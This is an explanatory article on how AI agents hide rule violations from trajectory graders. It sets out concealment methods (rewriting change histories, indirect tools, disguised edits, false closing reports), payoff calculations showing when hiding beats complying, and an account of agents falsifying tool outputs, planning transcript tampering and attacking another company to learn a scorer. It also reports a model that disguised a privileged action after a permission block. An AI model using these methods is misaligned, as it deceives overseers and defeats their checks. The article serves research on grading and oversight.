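# How AI agents hide rule violations from the graders that read their actions

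## What a trajectory grader sees, and what it means to hide a violation from it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored best. Many tasks have constraints, which are rules about how the agent may do the work, not what result it should reach. To enforce them, a developer can add a grader, usually another language model, that reads the record of the agent's actions and lowers the score when it finds a broken rule. Agents have sometimes broken a rule and then acted in ways that made the violation harder to notice.

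Suppose a company's billing program rounds discounts wrongly, so two of its forty tests fail. Each test is a short program that runs the billing code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. An agent gets the code, a shell and a file editor, and must make all forty tests pass without editing them. It could fix the rounding, or it could break the rule and change the result that a failing test expects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes experiments with a similar setup. A coding agent had to write a function without changing the test file, but some test files demanded two different outputs for the same input, so no honest solution could pass.

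### How a broken rule can earn full marks

A common training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) explains that attempts scoring above the average become more likely in future and those scoring below it less likely, while the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is everything the agent did and everything the tools returned, possibly over hundreds of steps. In the simplest setup, the whole trajectory receives a single score.

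That number often comes from an end-state grader, which checks only the final result. In the software-repair environments that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines, the reward comes from running tests on the project as the agent leaves it. Modifying or deleting tests is among the known ways to get that reward without solving the problem.

Suppose the billing agent makes eight attempts, and the check runs whatever test files it finds in the project. Five attempts leave a test failing and score 0. Two fix the rounding and score 1. One changes the tests' expected figures and also scores 1. The average is 0.375, so the three passing attempts are each 0.625 above it. Training reinforces all three equally, because the check has no input that could distinguish the edited tests from the fixes.

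A designer could close this gap by comparing the test files with the originals, but such a check works only if the violation changes the final state and someone thought to look for that change. If the rule were "do not look up the published fix", the repaired code might be identical whether or not the agent broke it. Li and Shi call such rules outcome-neutral. On their simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes learned to do the job but broke the rules in nearly every attempt.

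Evaluations of finished agents have the same blind spot. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, found 558 trajectories with violations, of which its mechanical check of the outcome missed 331. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on a customer-service benchmark and judged 27–78% of the reported successes to be corrupt. That count relies on a language model as judge and includes misstatements to the customer as well as forbidden actions.

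Breaking a rule does not always help an agent pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that, in an environment the team had already hardened, one coding model tampered with tests in 3.69% of its training attempts. Those attempts passed 47% of the time, against an average of 60%, while attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing.

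### Adding a grader that reads the record

A trajectory grader receives a record containing only the parts of the trajectory that the developer chose to store and show. The Qwen Team's record includes commands, network accesses, version-control operations, the files the agent opened or edited, and the final patch. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the judges in their benchmark the list of available tools, the whole conversation, and the agent's thoughts, tool calls and tool outputs in order. Even a record of that kind can be incomplete. If a command starts a script whose contents aren't stored, the grader receives the command and its output but nothing about what happened in between.

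*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each trajectory against a task-specific list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. The criteria fall under four headings: safe choice of tools, safe arguments to them, a safe final response, and helpfulness. If a trajectory satisfies a weighted share $p$ of the criteria under a heading, that heading scores $2p - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1, and a weighted average of the headings gives the main part of the reward. If the agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion, the whole heading gets a penalty score. Ordinary programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused the request, which a language model judges. Cao and colleagues instead give a language model the written policy and the full transcript, and they use its judgments for evaluation, not training. For the billing agent, a list of criteria might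 include whether any action changed a test file, whether the agent ran the full set of tests, and whether its closing report matches its actions.

A developer can also keep the task reward and subtract the grader's verdict from it. *hacktrace* (2026) uses the simplest form,

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the grader's score for cheating, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) gives a near-identical formula with the number of forbidden tool calls in place of $\psi$, although its training uses the two components to select and rank attempts and never optimises the formula directly.

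With $\lambda = 2$, if the grader flags the edited tests with full confidence, the attempt that edited them scores −1. The group average falls to 0.125, which puts the two real repairs 0.875 above average and the test-editing attempt 1.125 below. If the grader detects nothing, $\psi$ is 0 and the test-editing attempt is 0.625 above average, the same as the real repairs. Training therefore responds to a violation only to the extent that the grader detects it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal argument about incomplete records on this gap between what the agent did and what the grader detects.

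### Four ways to hide the edited tests

Concealment here means an action or output that lowers the chance that anyone notices a violation but does little or nothing for the task. It takes four main forms, which differ in what evidence they leave and where.

The agent can change or remove records. After editing the tests, it alters the project's change history, or the log that goes to the grader, so that the edit no longer appears there. The test files still differ from the originals, so anyone with an untouched copy can find the change by comparing them. A trace also remains in any log the agent cannot write to, such as one the surrounding software keeps on a separate machine. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes such a case. An earlier version of the model found a way to edit files it didn't have permission to edit, then took further steps to keep those edits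 out of the change history.

An agent can use an indirect tool to produce a forbidden effect without taking a step that looks forbidden. For example, if the grader's criteria cover the file editor, the agent can have a helper program make the change instead. The record then contains the launch of a program and no edit. The remaining evidence is the helper's code, if the developer stored it, and the difference between the files before and after. This counts as hiding if the agent could have used the editor and the helper's only advantage was keeping the edit out of the record. If access controls had blocked the editor from changing the test files, the helper would have been the only way to make the change, and using it would be circumvention rather than hiding.

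An agent can disguise a violation even when the grader sees the complete record. The agent makes the edit among thirty harmless ones and describes it as tidying up, or calls the old expected figures outdated. All the evidence is still in the step itself, but the grader has to compare what the step did with how the agent described it. When a permission system stopped an earlier version of Mythos Preview from launching a process with elevated permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried again with the elevation disguised. A further check stopped that attempt.

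Finally, the agent's closing report can be false. The agent writes that it corrected the rounding, left the tests as they were and saw all forty pass, but only the last claim is true. Its earlier actions contradict the other two, which a judge can notice only if it reads the whole record and not just the report. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a polished closing confirmation can lead a judge to credit a run whose underlying action failed. Cao and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent's claims about its actions match its tool calls, and Wang and colleagues, in scoring planning tasks, give the lowest mark to a trajectory in which the agent claims a tool call it never made. An agent can also use the deliverable to hide a violation. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model came upon the exact answer to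 an estimation question by a prohibited method, then worked the question out independently and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate.

Anthropic reports that such cases made up under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. All of them involved earlier versions of the model, and it found no clear case in the final one. It adds that the rate may be higher in settings where covering up is a more obvious option.

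### Violations that nobody hid

A grader can also miss a violation that the agent did nothing to hide. For example, the billing agent might edit the tests openly at step 140 of 200, and the grader might overlook that line. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created unconcealed violations by inserting single faults into correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent. When the agent issued a refund without the required eligibility check, the customer received the same reply as when the agent had done the check. On faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that read only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, because the evidence was in steps the judge never received. This result does not measure how well judges do with a complete record.

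An agent can also break a constraint by mistake. The billing agent might run an automatic formatter over the whole project without realising that the formatter rewrites the test files. This breaks the rule, but the record is intact and the agent did nothing to make the change harder to find.

Incomplete summaries are harder to classify as concealment, because any summary of 200 steps leaves most of them out. A report that omits the edited tests looks more like concealment if it lists every other changed file, but one report is weak evidence. *ScopeBench* has similarly ambiguous cases. In 46 of the trajectories that its outcome check missed, the agent had obtained the exact answer through a forbidden action but never put it into the deliverable. The agent could have been hiding the violation, or it could have changed its approach or failed to finish.

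### The counterfactual test

In such cases, it helps to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing if nobody graded that record. Suppose the billing agent rewrites the change history in 30 of 100 runs when told that a grader reads the history, and in none of 100 runs when told that nobody does. The grading explains the difference. This question applies only to the cover-up. The agent may edit the tests equally often in both sets of runs, since the edit earns the test reward either way.

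The comparison measures how often a behaviour occurs under two conditions, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent intended to deceive or had anything that could be called a plan. Baum and colleagues also avoid assuming hidden goals, because their argument is about what training selects for.

In a related experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what graders reward, then measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the job required; in another it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The divergence was small for an early reinforcement learning checkpoint and large for a late one. The measure does not distinguish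 a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to another end. The experiment also varied what the model believed the grader rewards, not whether a grader reads the record, and it used checkpoints that had no safety training. It therefore shows that a test of this type is feasible, but does not estimate how often deployed agents hide violations.

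The test compares rates, so it cannot show whether an agent hid a violation in any single trajectory. It also fails if the agent doesn't believe what it is told about the grading. A deeper problem is that an agent whose training rewarded vague descriptions of its edits may write them everywhere, graded or not, and the comparison would then show no difference. For that agent, we have to ask whether a twin trained without the grader would have picked up the same habit.

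### Hiding in actions and hiding in reasoning

Many agents write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes their actions, and a grader may or may not receive it. An agent can hide something in its actions and reveal it in its reasoning, or the reverse. If the billing agent reasons that it will change the expected figures and call this tidying up, its reasoning reveals the edit that its actions disguise. This helps explain why *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) found that a monitor reading the chain of thought can catch reward hacking, meaning a high score obtained in a way the designers did not intend, far more effectively than one limited to actions and outputs. In the reverse case, the agent's reasoning discusses only the rounding while it openly edits the tests.

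A trajectory can contain no written sign that a model is hiding a violation. Anthropic reports one training episode in which methods that read the model's internal activations found it reasoning about how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions, but its written reasoning mentioned none of this. The absence of such reasoning from the text does not prove hiding, since a model may not write down everything that shapes its actions. Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning before the final response is empty, because an agent might otherwise leave it out as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

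Baum and colleagues trace concealment to the incomplete record, because training that penalizes only noticed violations can favour an agent that complies only where it would be caught. Other researchers put more weight on tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly, so it can gain only by satisfying the scorer. Others point to agents that hid violations from the people they were working for. These explanations matter to a practical dispute over whether penalties for detected violations remove the behaviour or teach agents to hide it. Researchers also have not settled how reliably judges can find a hidden violation in a complete record, or whether developers can keep that record out of the agent's reach.

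## The view that grading an incomplete record rewards hiding

Training on a grader's verdict favours whatever behaviour looks best in the record the grader receives. If the record is incomplete, that behaviour may not be what the developer wanted, and hiding a bad outcome can score higher than avoiding one. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a theorem about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a person compares pairs of attempts, an algorithm infers from those choices how much the person values each outcome, and training pushes the model towards outcomes with a high inferred value. Earlier analyses assumed that the person sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues studied what an agent learns when the person sees only part of it.

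The problem is older than language-model agents. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

### The driver installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install a graphics card's driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the card. The driver installs without trouble, but the CUDA installation succeeds with probability $p$. Once the driver is in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. Normal logging shows either a success or an error. With error messages suppressed, a success still appears, but a failure leaves no line in the log, which is all the evaluator reads.

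The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ points, because the evaluator may dislike hidden errors more than visible ones.

Suppose the log shows that the driver went in and contains nothing about CUDA. Perhaps the agent stopped there, for a total of 1. Or perhaps it tried CUDA, failed and suppressed the error, for a total of $-4 - r$. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_H$, the silent log looks worth $1 - p_H(5 + r)$ on average. A visible failure is worth −4 for certain. The silent log therefore looks better than an honest error message whenever

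$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before suppressing errors stopped paying. Taking $p = 0.5$, $p_H = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the paper's formulas give these averages:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | Return as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
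| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Suppressing the errors doesn't make CUDA more likely to install. It appears one point better on average only because the evaluator scores failures, which make up half the attempts, at −2 instead of −4. RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent return, so it teaches the agent to suppress errors. The agent in this example hides a failure rather than a broken rule, but the incentive would be the same if the missing line recorded a forbidden step.

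A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the best course is to stop, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping produces the same log as a hidden failure, so the evaluator values it at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation with full logging, for a true return of −2.5, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

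### From the example to a theorem

Lang and colleagues write $s$ for the sequence of states that the world passes through during one attempt, and $G(s)$ for its true return, the total value of that sequence to the evaluator. The evaluator doesn't see $s$, only observations $O(s)$, such as a log. From these the evaluator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which assigns a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might have occurred. The return as it appears to the evaluator is the average of the true returns under that belief:

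$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, here the one the model has learned. Its true value, $J(\pi)$, is the average of $G$ over the attempts it produces, and its apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over those attempts. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of what happened. If each state always produces the same observation and there is enough comparison data, a policy is optimal under RLHF when it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

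The evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which it looks better than it was, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong relative to a reference policy. They write $\overline{E}^+$ for the evaluator's average overestimate of a policy's attempts and $\overline{E}^-$ for the average underestimate. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if $\overline{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference policy's, meaning that the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if $\overline{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower, meaning that the agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work but does worse work as a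 result. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's results and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their central result, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $J$ with a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that neither policy maximises the other's objective. Under those conditions, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

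The proof depends on an identity that holds for every policy:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value must grow. This can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation because the apparent value also rose, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification because the true value also fell. In the table above, switching from logged to suppressed errors lowers the true return by 0.5 and raises the apparent return by 1.0, and the entire 1.5 increase in the gap is overestimation.

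The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, or that the agent will hide things when they differ, since overjustification alone would satisfy the theorem. An evaluator's mistakes do no harm if the best policy still looks best. In one of the paper's examples, the optimal action looks better than it is, and RLHF still selects it.

Lang and colleagues checked the theory by simulation. They used the driver task and a second task in which an agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation adds no line to the normal log, so the agent can skip it and let a trusting evaluator assume it happened. A program acted as the evaluator and supplied choice probabilities for 28 pairs of attempts. The researchers fitted a reward model to those probabilities, then computed the best policy under it.

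Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings the paper tabulates. When the researchers varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hidden errors, the policy switched from suppressing errors to logging them exactly where the formula for $p_H$ predicts. The NumPy task matched its own formula except in four settings. These tasks have few states, and the method computes the best policy directly instead of relying on an agent to discover it. The simulation therefore confirms that the incentive exists, but it cannot show that a language model would find and follow it.

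### What a better-informed evaluator changes

The incentive to hide depends on what the evaluator believes about the agent. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, the apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals the true return $J$ and the incentive disappears. In the driver example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always tries CUDA with errors suppressed also knows from a silent log that the attempt failed. The apparent return of that policy then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0, below the 3.5 for honest logging. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. They would be especially hard to meet during training, because the policy changes with every update, which also changes what a silent log means.

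A more modest remedy is to leave the evaluator's belief as it is and correct for it in the learning algorithm. If the developer knows the belief, the algorithm can look for true returns that would explain the evaluator's choices. Theorem 5.2 describes how far this can go. The choices determine $G$ up to an added constant and an added function $G'$, where

$$G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

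The first condition means that $G'$ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation, so adding it doesn't change the evaluator's choices. The second means that $G'$ could arise from assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards along the sequence. If zero is the only function that meets both conditions, the feedback is enough to recover the true return.

Modelling the evaluator correctly is enough in the NumPy task but not in the driver task. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only a weighted average of the values of the two kinds of success. A return function can still fit all the feedback if it greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed and compensates by undervaluing success with normal logging. An agent that maximises this function learns to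 suppress errors.

When no such ambiguity exists, a small mistake in the developer's model of the evaluator's belief causes only a small mistake in the inferred return (Theorem 5.4). In the simulation, the corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of the four settings in the table. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because their theory predicts a remaining ambiguity there too.

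Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so a developer couldn't write down their beliefs in that form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's belief as a set of features, with a number for how strongly each one seems to be present. For the billing agent from the previous section, one feature might be that the tests are unchanged. The model also covers evaluators who receive the entire trajectory but can't judge it correctly. The argument therefore applies to complete records too, since a grader that misreads a disguised edit also has a false belief about what happened. Because nobody has an explicit list of the features an evaluator uses, Lang and Forré propose building the belief model from a large pretrained model. Their work is theoretical and does not test this proposal.

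Lang and colleagues' model also doesn't cover an agent that writes its own closing report, because observations in the model depend only on the state of the world. The driver example fits because it treats a hidden failure and a visible failure as different states, each with its own log entry. The paper deliberately leaves out systems that tell the evaluator how their actions turned out, such as an AI that manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing when they aren't.

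*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant whose actions can affect what a human observes. An action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. This is close to the definition of concealment used here. The paper shows that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. But this case differs from that of an agent that writes its own record and earns reward from a grader's verdict on it, because the assistant shares the human's goals and sometimes blocks one piece of information to communicate a more important one.

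### A worked payoff example

A trajectory grader's verdict enters the reward directly, so the algorithm doesn't need to infer what an evaluator values. A simple example with invented numbers shows when hiding increases the reward.

Suppose that an agent which complies with the rules passes a task 35% of the time, while one that violates them passes 95% of the time. Passing earns 1 point. If the grader detects a violation it subtracts 1 point, whether or not the agent passed. The grader catches 90% of open violations but only 20% of hidden ones. Hiding costs 0.05, perhaps because the additional steps sometimes spoil the work. The average payoffs are:

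| Behaviour | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Violating openly | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Violating and hiding it | 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.70 |

The grader removes the incentive to violate openly, but a hidden violation scores twice as much as complying. If the developer wants to subtract a point for every violation, caught or not, the hidden violation's true value is −0.10. The verdict overstates that value by 0.80, the probability that the grader misses the violation. Hiding has a higher apparent value and a larger overestimation error than complying, so it meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation.

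To find the catch rate at which hiding stops paying, let $q$ be the share of hidden violations that the grader catches. Hiding and complying earn the same when

$$0.95 - q - 0.05 = 0.35,$$

which gives $q = 0.55$. If the grader catches more than 55% of hidden violations, complying pays better.

If the task is impossible to complete honestly, complying earns 0 and the break-even rate rises to 0.90. The view that agents hide violations to satisfy a scorer starts from tasks like this. Even at 0.90, an open violation would still earn 0.05, which is more than complying earns. For complying to earn the most, the grader would also have to catch more than 95% of open violations.

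A developer who doubles the penalty to 2 lowers the payoff for an open violation to −0.85 and for a hidden one to 0.50. Hiding still beats complying, and its advantage over violating openly grows from 0.65 to 1.35. With these catch rates, complying becomes the best option only when the penalty exceeds 2.75. If the grader also wrongly flags 5% of compliant attempts, the penalty has to exceed about 3.7, and a compliant agent then earns only about 0.17 per attempt.

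The example keeps catch rates fixed, but training may change how the agent hides violations and how often it succeeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that penalising what a grader detects could lead to evasive behaviour. Experiments with real graders have begun to test this.

### A behaviour must occur before training can reward it

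A high reward for hiding has no effect on an agent that never hides anything. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of the group-based training described in the previous section. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives how GRPO changes the probability of each possible behaviour. Because scores measured from the group's average add up to zero, GRPO does not change the probabilities of behaviours that were not sampled.

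An incentive to hide can exist without an agent discovering it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, describes an experiment on tasks where the output alone is enough to reveal reward hacking. The hacks that emerged were often lazy and obvious. More hidden ones almost never occurred during training, so training had little chance to reinforce them. This is only one experiment on a narrow type of task.

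How long discovery takes depends on how often the agent hides violations at the start. Suppose it does so in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and each training update uses 256 attempts. On average, the agent will hide a violation about once every four updates. If the starting rate is one in a million, it will do so about once every 3,900 updates, and training may end before the first one.

Once a hidden violation occurs, comparing it with the rest of its group can reinforce it strongly. With the payoffs above, suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard task comply and fail, while the eighth violates the rules, hides it and passes undetected. The seven score 0 and the hidden violation scores 0.95, which is 0.83 above the group average. If the grader catches the violation instead, that attempt scores −0.05, which is only 0.04 below the average because the honest attempts also failed.

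The push toward hiding is weaker on an easier task. If four of the seven compliant attempts pass, an undetected hidden violation scores 0.33 above the average, compared with 0.38 for each honest pass. Hiding therefore gains most on tasks that the agent can rarely complete honestly, even when an honest solution exists.

Reinforcement also makes hiding more frequent, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. If each occurrence raised the odds of hiding by a tenth on average, including the times the grader catches it, a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would double in about 20 updates of 256 attempts each. It would double again after about 10 more updates, and again after about 5 more. The constant tenth is only for illustration, and the calculation also assumes that rewarding hiding on one task makes the agent more likely to hide on others.

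*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO does not identify which individual action caused a success. If an agent edits the tests, describes the edit as tidying up, and passes undetected, GRPO reinforces both steps, even if the grader would have missed the edit without the description. An agent could therefore learn to write misleading descriptions from attempts where the description made no difference.

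A theoretical result also supports amplification. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under mild assumptions, GRPO's probability of success converges to a value above the starting model's. Success here means earning the reward. If undetected violations earn it, a higher success rate may include more of them, although the proof doesn't show whether successes with or without violations will increase.

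Rare behaviours may grow more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. *CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence that GRPO preferentially reinforces trajectories that were already likely and neglects rare ones. An honest solution that the agent finds fairly often could displace a hidden violation that it finds once in a thousand attempts, even if the violation earns a slightly higher reward. This is less likely on tasks where the agent almost never finds an honest solution.

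An agent may also be able to discover hiding without relying on chance. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt the same software task several times with access to its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. They then trained the model to make similar decisions without that history. Its average success rate on 749 tasks rose from 5.3% to 51.4%, while a conventional reinforcement learning baseline reached 17.7% using 9.6 times as many attempts. The study did not involve concealment, but if the feedback included what a grader had flagged, an agent might need far fewer attempts than random sampling would to learn which violations go unnoticed.

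## The view that agents hide violations to pass a scorer on tasks they cannot complete

An agent with an impossible task can pass only by breaking the rules, and if it believes the scorer looks for violations, it also has to hide what it did. OpenAI explained its own agents' behavior this way in August 2026, after the agents spent days trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems while doing so. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI treats the agents' attempts to tamper with their records as reward hacking aimed at automated graders. It blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents, and adds that training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

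Lang and colleagues' argument starts from gaps in what the evaluator sees, while OpenAI's starts from what the agent must do to pass and what it thinks the scorer will check. An agent trying to pass a check it expects may try to create a gap in a complete record or hide things from a grader that doesn't exist, and the agents did both in July 2026.

### Hiding from a grader that did not exist

ExploitGym is a benchmark that gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability. The agent must use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that serves as proof. The instructions said that agents would fail if they got in any other way. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability, so those tasks have no permitted solution.

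OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks to measure what its models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software repository. The main account of what they did there is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

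Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the benchmark's paper, which counts a task as solved only if the flag is correct and the agent used the intended vulnerability to get it. They concluded that a language model would read their transcripts, find where the flag first appeared, and fail any agent that had obtained it illegitimately. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", and some warned newcomers to keep their transcripts clean by not looking at their flags.

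In other words, the agents expected a trajectory grader. OpenAI had actually given them an end-state grader that checked the flag and never looked at how they got it. According to METR, they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they worked on three ways to make their cheating look legitimate:

| Approach | What it could achieve | How far the agents got by July 13 |
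|---|---|---|
| Replace the target with an easier version | Stage a legitimate-looking break-in, but not hide that the agent already had the flag | Built easier versions, but METR never saw one replace a target |
| Alter transcripts and logs | Stage a break-in, and also hide earlier cheating if the agent could change stored entries | Falsified some tool outputs, but METR saw no successful change to entries already in its transcripts |
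| Interfere with the scoring process | Both | Learned part of the command that starts the scorer, but found no general way to fool it |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. About 700 agents joined, many of them hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR used a language model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' trajectories, so at least 86 were classified as interested in both. For the primary motive, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or trajectories for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

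OpenAI, by contrast, names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack in its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because of their beliefs about the grader. The difference matters here because an agent that steals a solution is cheating, while one that steals the scorer's code so that its cheating will pass inspection is preparing to hide. METR's figures suggest that the second motive was more common, but with so much overlap the ranking is uncertain.

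### How many agents tampered with their transcripts

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI had selected 1,196 of them by searching for agents that used the main message board, and most of the others because they contained signs of the intrusion. So the resulting percentages apply to agents that had already found the board, not to all the agents that attempted ExploitGym.

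At least 20% of these agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because the classifier seems to have applied the definition narrowly. Some of METR's earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted other kinds of interference with the scorer.

Fewer agents succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the transcript shows a false output or a different command from the one that ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests like this one. Some agents had discussed using the technique to fake a whole break-in, but METR found none that had done so.

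Agents improved the technique over several days. At first they could only add false text to a real output, but by July 11 they could suppress the real output altogether. The preparations still remained visible in the transcript, as did the flag if the agent had already seen it. To remove that evidence, some agents edited the log files they could reach. They usually recognised that a scorer would probably read a different copy, but some deleted entries anyway in case it helped. Others tried to trigger a system reset that would have erased recent activity from the real transcript. METR saw no sign that they succeeded, but a successful reset would also have erased some of the evidence.

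These counts depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading and was one of the two models under investigation. It missed several falsifications that METR knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7%. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. More elaborate falsification would also be harder to find, but METR doubts that it occurred, because it would then expect cases of intermediate severity too and found none.

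### Did false outputs reach OpenAI's logs?

METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool trajectories affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR does not explain the difference, because the two organisations published on the same day and METR had not seen OpenAI's report and was not tasked with checking its claims.

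OpenAI may have meant only that no agent changed a log after the system had stored it. METR saw no successful case of that either. If an agent falsifies an output before it is logged, the log can still be intact in the sense that it accurately copies the false output. But this interpretation fits OpenAI's wording poorly, since a falsified output is a plain example of a manipulated tool trajectory. It is also not very reassuring, because a grader that read such a log would still receive false information.

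Another possibility is that OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave METR, perhaps one collected at a point the agents couldn't reach. Both statements would then be true. But METR guesses that if OpenAI had used a model to check transcripts, the model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received.

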